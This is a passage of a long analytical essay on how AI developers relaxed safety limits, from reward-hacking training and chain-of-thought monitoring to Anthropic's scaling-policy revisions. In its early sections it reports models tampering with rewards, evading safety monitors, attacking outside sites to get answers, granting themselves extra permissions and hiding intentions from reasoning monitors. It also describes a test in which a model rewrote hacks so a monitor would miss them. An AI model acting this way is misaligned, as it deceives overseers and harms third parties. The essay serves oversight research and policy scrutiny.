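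- In another, it read notes from an earlier agent, which had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real, then attacked it to get the answers.

In other tests, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations. That comparison is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the model was not already willing to do these things.

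Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader, or when misbehaviour would not have earned it a high score. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. This is more reassuring than the 2025 result, in which the model did try to sabotage research. The two models learned to cheat in different ways and may have been quite different to begin with, so it is hard to say which result better indicates how a commercial system would behave.

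The problem is also harder to find because it is narrow. According to the study's summary, it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. A model that misbehaves only when there is a score to win is still unsafe for most of the work that developers sell, since coding agents spend much of their time trying to make tests pass.

Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. "Plausible" is about right, because they deliberately chose vulnerable environments and tested the model in simulations. They showed that this kind of training can cause such attacks, but not how much it contributed to the July incidents, where the models had gone through different training with more safeguards.

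### Safeguards in place of a limit

Anthropic's April 2026 account of how it trained Claude Mythos Preview describes what the company does instead of avoiding outcome reward. Anthropic accepts part of the theory behind the *Science* proposal, writing that training that rewards long-range planning could in principle lead a model to seek power, even if every rewarded result was harmless.

Anthropic's first safeguard is to inspect environments before using them. It runs a general check for ways to cheat and a separate check for tasks that would encourage the model to pursue goals in the wider world, or in which gaining resources or influence would help it earn the reward. Anthropic found no environment that scored highly on the second check. Using the first, it found and fixed many faults but missed some, and it has not measured how well that check works.

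Anthropic also uses automated monitors to look for bad behaviour during training. When Anthropic tested a key part of this system on realistic examples, the monitor detected about 90% of the reward hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. It was less reliable when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed one hack because an inoculation prompt, itself a safeguard, had described the hack as allowed.

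Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite reward hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. No hack fell below the threshold for a serious alarm after a single rewrite. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. Overall, it judged that it had mitigated but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview.

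One of Anthropic's remedies resembles process supervision. After early internal use showed the model giving itself extra permissions and taking destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added environments that penalise such behaviour and give no reward for finishing the task. If they had also rewarded success, the model might have learned to do the same things more secretly.

Anthropic used its pause after the July incidents to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Axios reported that some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools at the end of August, so a company can evidently do without some outcome-based training for a while. But none of these measures limits outcome reward itself.

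### The limit on training against written reasoning

Outcome reward had one unexpected benefit for safety. It produced models that write down much of their thinking, often in plain language, in what researchers call a chain of thought. In OpenAI's experiment with the software projects, a second model that read this reasoning along with the agent's actions was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists such monitoring as one of the company's layers of defence.

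OpenAI tried punishing a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, and published the results in March 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that models under enough of this pressure learned to hide their intentions and still did a lot of reward hacking. This left the developer unable to detect the cheating by reading the models' reasoning.

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and more than 40 other researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They asked developers to consider how training would affect readability and to track whether it was getting worse. They did not propose an absolute ban on training that affects reasoning, and the employees' signatures did not commit their companies.

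In 2023 Anthropic hoped to give feedback on the steps of a model's work, but in 2026 it tries not to. Ought's method relied on the steps really producing the result, which they did because separate components carried them out and passed on their work. A reasoning model may not meet this condition, because a single network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and some of what determines the answer may never appear in the text. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model can change the text without changing whatever else determines the answer.

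Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, since studies have found many cases where models leave out unflattering information. It makes a weaker claim about Mythos Preview, which is that keeping a plan out of the written reasoning limits how elaborate the plan can be, because difficult work benefits from being written out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made it their practice not to train against this reasoning. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained R1 partly on how its reasoning looked. The reasoning of R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language. This pressure was mild, and it made the reasoning easier for people to follow.

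### The lapses disclosed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the programs that calculate rewards access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error was confined to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

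Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error of this kind with Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples but came near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the reward, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether to avoid this. Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward.

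OpenAI followed with its own disclosure in May. It had built a system to detect this mistake automatically, and it searched past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. In August, Anthropic revised its figures and added newer models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the revised figures from the company's report.

| Model | Share of episodes affected |
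|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking may refer to only part of its training. Anthropic's August figures count episodes it actually trained on, which might explain why the figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8%. The August figures may still be too low, since Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more sources of the leak after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks the error substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

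OpenAI concluded that its own error had probably done little harm. The graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how easily a monitor could detect bad behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and got the same score.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis before publishing it. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. If 1.5% of episodes were affected, and a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, the grader might penalize the mention in only 15 of every million episodes (Redwood's figure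 is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire, and OpenAI's measurements would barely change.

OpenAI answered part of this worry with experiments in which similar or greater pressure did not change various features of a model's reasoning. Redwood found these convincing for the features OpenAI had tested but thought that rare admissions might disappear faster. Commercial training runs are also so large that a tiny share of one may contain more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on the subject. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the error had suppressed evidence of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model when it had to reason through a harmful action, but OpenAI would have lost an early warning about the model's goals.

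Commercial pressure doesn't explain these lapses well, because neither company gained anything obvious from letting graders see the reasoning. Redwood guessed that many teams at Anthropic build environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It thought someone looking at 100 random examples of what the reward programs received would probably have spotted the larger error within a few hours. A reliable process for catching such errors might have taken one person a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, but they suggest that keeping this limit is a much smaller burden than giving up outcome reward would have been.

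Redwood also noted in Anthropic's defence that the company did not rely much on its models' written reasoning to argue that they were safe, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority. OpenAI has relied on written reasoning more since the Hugging Face attack, so a model that had learned to leave things out of it would now weaken one of OpenAI's main safeguards.

Even if companies prevented every such accident, the reasoning might not stay readable. Companies train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model could learn to conceal its reasoning from an older one's text. Rewarding the final answer can also change the reasoning, because the model does not keep the two entirely separate. Redwood thinks it is very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental training OpenAI disclosed.

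## Anthropic's promise to pause: adopted in 2023, dropped in 2026

The limits in the earlier cases applied to particular systems, and the companies could relax them whenever they chose. Anthropic tried to make its own limits harder to relax. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), committing to stop training or releasing more capable models if it lacked the necessary safeguards, even if its rivals continued. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a much narrower one. Nine months later it delayed training its next model anyway.

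### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) based the policy loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help anyone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

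Some precautions had to be ready before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, because a thief could misuse a model that the company had never released. Security had to be good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and a government could do so only at significant expense. Other precautions had to be ready before anyone used the model. For example, outside experts had to try hard to get dangerous help from it and fail.

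The pause was part of a testing procedure:

1. Anthropic would test a model for the next level's dangerous abilities every time its effective computing power (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months.
2. The tests would give a warning early, while the model was still about a sixfold increase short of the real danger. A model that just passed one test safely could grow at most fourfold before the next, so it should not reach the danger point in between.
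3. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security was ready, training could continue.
4. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place.

Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to customers during one. It also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

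Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. But Anthropic's board could amend any part of it. The company expected most amendments to be small, such as a new safety level or a change to the tests.

### Two years of revisions

The first big revision, in October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but made the tests less specific. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the fixed sixfold margin and lengthened the three-month interval to six months because the old schedule left teams too little time to improve their tests. Signs that a model could copy itself would now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

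In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise from its 2023 policy, which was to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. The promise was meant to ensure that the company never had a dangerous model without a rule for what came next. Anthropic now thought this added unnecessary complexity, because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

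This became controversial on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the company had not defined ASL-4 as it had promised. Anthropic had not broken the policy then in force, because it had removed the promise 52 days earlier, just before it would have had to define ASL-4. The higher levels were still largely undefined in February 2026.

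Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a released model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, though the timing gives reason for suspicion.

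In the same version, Anthropic had already changed its position on rivals. A footnote said that if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. Anthropic had also dropped its promise about finances, saying only that it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

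OpenAI had published a similar clause in April 2025, in a revision of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

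OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's footnote in one way, because it applied only after a rival had released something. Both companies still applied their safeguards by default and treated competition as grounds for an exception.

### The old and new conditions

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed this. Anthropic promised to delay only under certain conditions, most of which depended on its competitors.

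| Situation | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is about to outgrow Anthropic's safeguards | Pause training or delay release until the required safeguards are in place. | No general duty to pause. Anthropic assesses the risk and publishes its reasons for going ahead. |
| Rivals are careless | The duty to pause still applies, except in an extreme emergency. | Anthropic may go ahead. If its case depends heavily on the risk from rivals, its board and an outside trust must approve. |
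| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | The duty to pause applies. | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. |
| All rivals with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk | The duty to pause applies. | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own protection is at least as good. |

A "highly capable" model here means one that can speed up AI research so much that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year.

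Neither of the remaining promises to delay is likely to apply often. The one that depends on a clear lead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge. The new policy does not oblige Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

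In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the public more. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. For the most capable models, an outside organisation must review the risk report if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge it. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop if the reviewer disagrees. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

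### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had not given the clear signal it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Although it took precautions anyway, it could hardly persuade other companies or governments to act on such ambiguous evidence.

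Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help by the time models became very dangerous, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards might be impossible without that help. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security able to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require assistance from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

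Another argument in the policy is that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

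Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2012, now worked at Anthropic and had led the development of the new version. In a LessWrong post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took significant responsibility for the change and wrote that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He accepted that Anthropic was to blame for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. His main objection to the old rules was that they created bad incentives. If a company must stop unless it meets an impossible standard, its staff will be under great pressure to conclude that the model is not dangerous or that the safeguards are good enough.

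### Whether the change was justified

The policy's early record supports part of this defence. ASL-3 was difficult but achievable, and Anthropic says that having to meet it pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, agrees that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic does not list a pause among the policy's successes. The rule seems to have worked mainly as a deadline, which would motivate little work if nobody could meet it.

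But the pause was meant for cases where Anthropic could not meet the standard. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it would stop whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to make them safe, and it knew that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs. Its later discovery that some safeguards were out of reach meant that the rule might soon apply, not that the rule was flawed.

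The argument about rivals has a similar weakness. A company needs a promise to pause mainly when pausing would let competitors get ahead. A promise that lapses under those conditions covers only the cases in which stopping would have been easy. Anthropic had understood this in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. It gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared, with one company paused and the rest racing ahead, which it conceded in the new policy "has not yet arisen".

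Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic did not violate the policy's text, because the board had always been able to amend it. But the 2023 text led readers to expect small amendments, with a substantial loosening only in an emergency, so people who joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise have a fair complaint.

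Anthropic was right that a pause by one company would not stop the others, but it would still reduce the risk from that company's own models and might put pressure on competitors or governments. There is also some evidence that a company in a close race can keep such a promise. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, partly in response to its own rule on "Critical" hacking ability, and stayed near the front. However, pausing for two weeks is easier than waiting for security that nobody knows how to build.

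### The pressure to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly.

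Anthropic had offered risk reports in place of the pause. In October METR, whose founders had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, published a review of part of the latest one. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

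The review shows that outside scrutiny can be frank. It also suggests that the reports would give little protection if models became more dangerous, because METR's reassurance came largely from what the models could not yet do.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision to drop the commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories wanted AI to advance faster, so they did not all object for the same reason. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described the initial public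 offering, which raised $81 billion, as the largest on record.

### The delay of November 2026

Eleven days after the stock market debut, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. He wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic would use the time mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (passage quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

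He described several other measures:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. It had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones.
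- It had moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The 2023 policy barely covered the risk that a new model helps build its successor before anyone understands the new model well. The 14-day wait addresses that risk. Amodei suggested that the law should require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

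Forecasters expected these measures to have very different effects. The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic did not stop its research and can still find better methods and improve existing models while pretraining is delayed.

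The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it as AI research became automated. Lifland expected it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Even Amodei's proposed 60-day wait would add much less than the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

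All these numbers depend on a disputed model of how AI might speed up its own development, and they measure only time. Anthropic said it wanted better security before training a more powerful model, and six weeks of work could make the weights noticeably harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrived just two days later.

Reactions to the announcement were mixed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected to Amodei's larger strategy, a "race to the top" in which Anthropic sets an example that others feel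 pressure to copy. Mowshowitz argued that because the strategy works best for a company at the front, it also draws everyone into a faster race towards superintelligence.

The delay weakens the case that Anthropic made in February. Anthropic accepted a disadvantage on its own in a close race, although no law required it to and there was no evidence that its rivals would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still maintained that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he evidently did not think this of a short delay by one company.

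The six-week delay in 2026 also differed from the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023. Under the old policy, a test would have started the pause and specified safeguards would have ended it, so outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had followed its rule. In 2026 Anthropic's leaders decided when to stop. Amodei said they could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

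One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations "employee-like access", so they may be able to find out whether the pause is real, if they can see how the company uses its computers during those weeks and are free to publish what they learn.

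## Why the limits gave way: the seven cases compared

Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause and gave its reasons in a new version of its policy. Other limits ended more quietly, with a change log entry, a new setting, or an internet connection that nobody knew was open.

| Limit | Set | Relaxed | Reason given | What replaced it | Harm measured since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI approves each GPT-3 application | 2020 | October–November 2022 | "An outcomes-based approach" | Monitoring and written rules | No published figure for what monitoring misses |
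| OpenAI's browser only reads pages, and its models' code runs offline | March 2023 (Codex: May 2025) | January 2025 (Codex: June 2025) | More useful products | Confirmation requests, monitors, lists of permitted sites | In tests on GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts |
| Models stay offline during hacking tests | By February 2025 at Anthropic | Never deliberately; isolation failed in 2026 | A misunderstanding (Anthropic); unknown software flaws (OpenAI) | Stricter isolation | Break-ins at Hugging Face and at least three other organisations |
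| A person approves Claude Code's commands | 2025, at launch | August 2026 | People approved nearly everything | A classifier | The classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands in an experiment; people missed 86% |
| ChatGPT forgets each conversation | November 2022, as a default | February 2024 | Users would not have to repeat themselves | Controls to view, delete or switch off memories | In tests, GPT-5.2 adopted users' mistaken moral views up to 41% of the time with memory, 6% with the full conversation |
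| Developers avoid rewarding results alone | Proposed by 2022, never adopted | Does not apply; OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 | Better reasoning | Checks on training tasks, monitors | Models that learned to cheat tried sabotage or attacked outsiders in simulations |
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind | September 2023 | February 2026 | Unclear tests, careless rivals, no help from government | Risk reports and narrower promises | No measurement |

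Companies deliberately relaxed five of the seven limits, each in less than three years. Customers could connect Codex to the internet after only 18 days, and Microsoft started to raise Bing Chat's cap on conversation length after only five days.

Most of the figures in the last column come from experiments, some run by the company that made the change. They measure how often a safeguard fails in a test, not how many people were harmed. Only the failures during hacking tests have known victims outside the companies.

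### Four explanations

The most obvious reason for relaxing a limit is that customers would pay for what it blocked. A company may also have been catching up with rivals, found that the limit achieved little, or replaced it with something better. Several of these reasons can apply to the same case, and the entries below are judgements based on the public record.

| Limit | Customers paid for what it blocked | Rivals already offered it | It protected little | A better safeguard replaced it |
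|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of GPT-3 applications | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Read-only browser, offline code | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Isolation during tests | No | No | No | Yes, after it failed |
| Approval of Claude Code's commands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No memory between conversations | Yes | Only for later companies | No | No |
| No reward for results alone | Indirectly | Only for later companies | Never in force | No |
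| Promise to pause | Indirectly | Not yet, by Anthropic's account | Unclear | No |

Customer demand fits more of the cases than any other explanation, but that is weak evidence for it, because almost any restriction on a useful product blocks something that somebody would buy. Limits that companies kept even though customers wanted them removed are more informative. For example, Anthropic still sells the unrestricted version of its Mythos models only to organisations it has vetted, although plenty of others would presumably pay for it.

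Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic's refusal was a limit on a customer's use of the model rather than on its design, but it shows that developers do not always give in to a large customer's demands.

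Competition better explains why companies relaxed a limit after a rival had done so than why the first company did. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web in March 2023, which put it "on par with Microsoft's new Bing", according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023). Claude got web search two years later, when its main competitors already had it. But OpenAI was the first to add memory, and Anthropic let developers give Claude control of a computer three months before OpenAI released Operator. If competition drove those decisions, it was because the companies hoped to get ahead or feared falling behind.

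Some limits protected very little. OpenAI's caps on the length of GPT-3's output hardly affected how often people broke the rules. The offline sandbox of March 2023 had a different weakness, which the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out the next day. OpenAI had cut its code tool off from the internet because of possible effects on the real world, but a partnership with Zapier, a service that links programs together, let ChatGPT carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. The sandbox still gave some protection, because Zapier accepts only defined requests while code with internet access can attempt anything, but it left several other routes to the real world open.

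A limit can also provide little protection because of how the company designed it. Claude Code, for example, relied on people to spot a dangerous command in a stream of harmless ones.

Claude Code is also the only case in which the company already had good evidence, when it deliberately changed a limit, that the replacement worked better. In the other cases, better safeguards tended to come after the change. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and learned to defend agents through selling them. Its largest published improvements in resisting prompt injection date from 2026.

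### How much the companies stood to gain

When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside tools, it already had an estimate of how much difference they might make. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a database of 19,265 work tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged which tasks a language model could help people do faster. The paper estimated that workers in the United States could complete about 15% of their tasks significantly faster at the same quality with a model alone, and between 47 and 56% with software built on top of the model.

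The contrast is even larger in the human ratings, where only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to models' existing language and code abilities. Adding software and other kinds of generative AI raised this to as much as 49%.

Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The company cited the finding in its plugins announcement as a sign that tools would have wide effects on society, but it was just as clearly a sign that tools could make a model much more valuable.

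These figures measure technical potential. The study did not predict how quickly businesses would adopt the software or what they would pay for it. It also covered many kinds of software that none of the limits in the table would have blocked. Its examples include a legal research product that looks up cases so the model is less likely to invent them, and a product that suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject. Both fit Karnofsky's idea of a tool. So the jump from 15% to about half is an upper bound on what companies gained by letting models act, and the true figure could be much lower.

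Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This twelvefold growth came in a year when Anthropic's agents became more capable and needed less approval. However, the total covers everything the company sells, and better models would have raised it even if every permission prompt had stayed in place.

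The same filing contains some evidence of competition. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may be part of the reason, though the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for the loss.

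Anthropic could have afforded a pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate with no revenue. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company signs contracts of that size only if it expects to keep growing fast, and a long pause would put that growth at risk.

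Anthropic's legal form is meant to weaken this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The prospectus also warns investors that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and that Anthropic might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it does show that Anthropic knew about the risk while it was making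 its agents more autonomous.

Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's prospectus in late October and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone else. The delay was short and research continued, so his first conclusion was only partly wrong.

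### What people inside the companies said

Google changed its attitude to risk within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In 2020 it had judged its chatbot Meena too risky to release. In December 2022 its leaders reportedly told staff that the technology could damage Google's reputation, so it would have to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to the website techyes (2022). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". In an internal presentation, the company gave priority to accuracy and safety in a planned version of search with a chatbot. For other products, it set a "lower bar" and would try to curb problems such as misinformation instead of preventing them, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald.

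The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, and that staff at Meta circulated memos asking for faster approvals. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft announced Bing Chat (Fast Company Middle East).

In March 2023 two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people quoted in the Times investigation *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, republished by Communications Today. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to release Bard, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and listed more risks. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had limited the release because of these debates.

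At Microsoft that month, the executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He thought the first company with a product would win in the long run simply because it started first, and that the difference was sometimes "measured in weeks". Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, told the Times that the company's commitment "remains steadfast".

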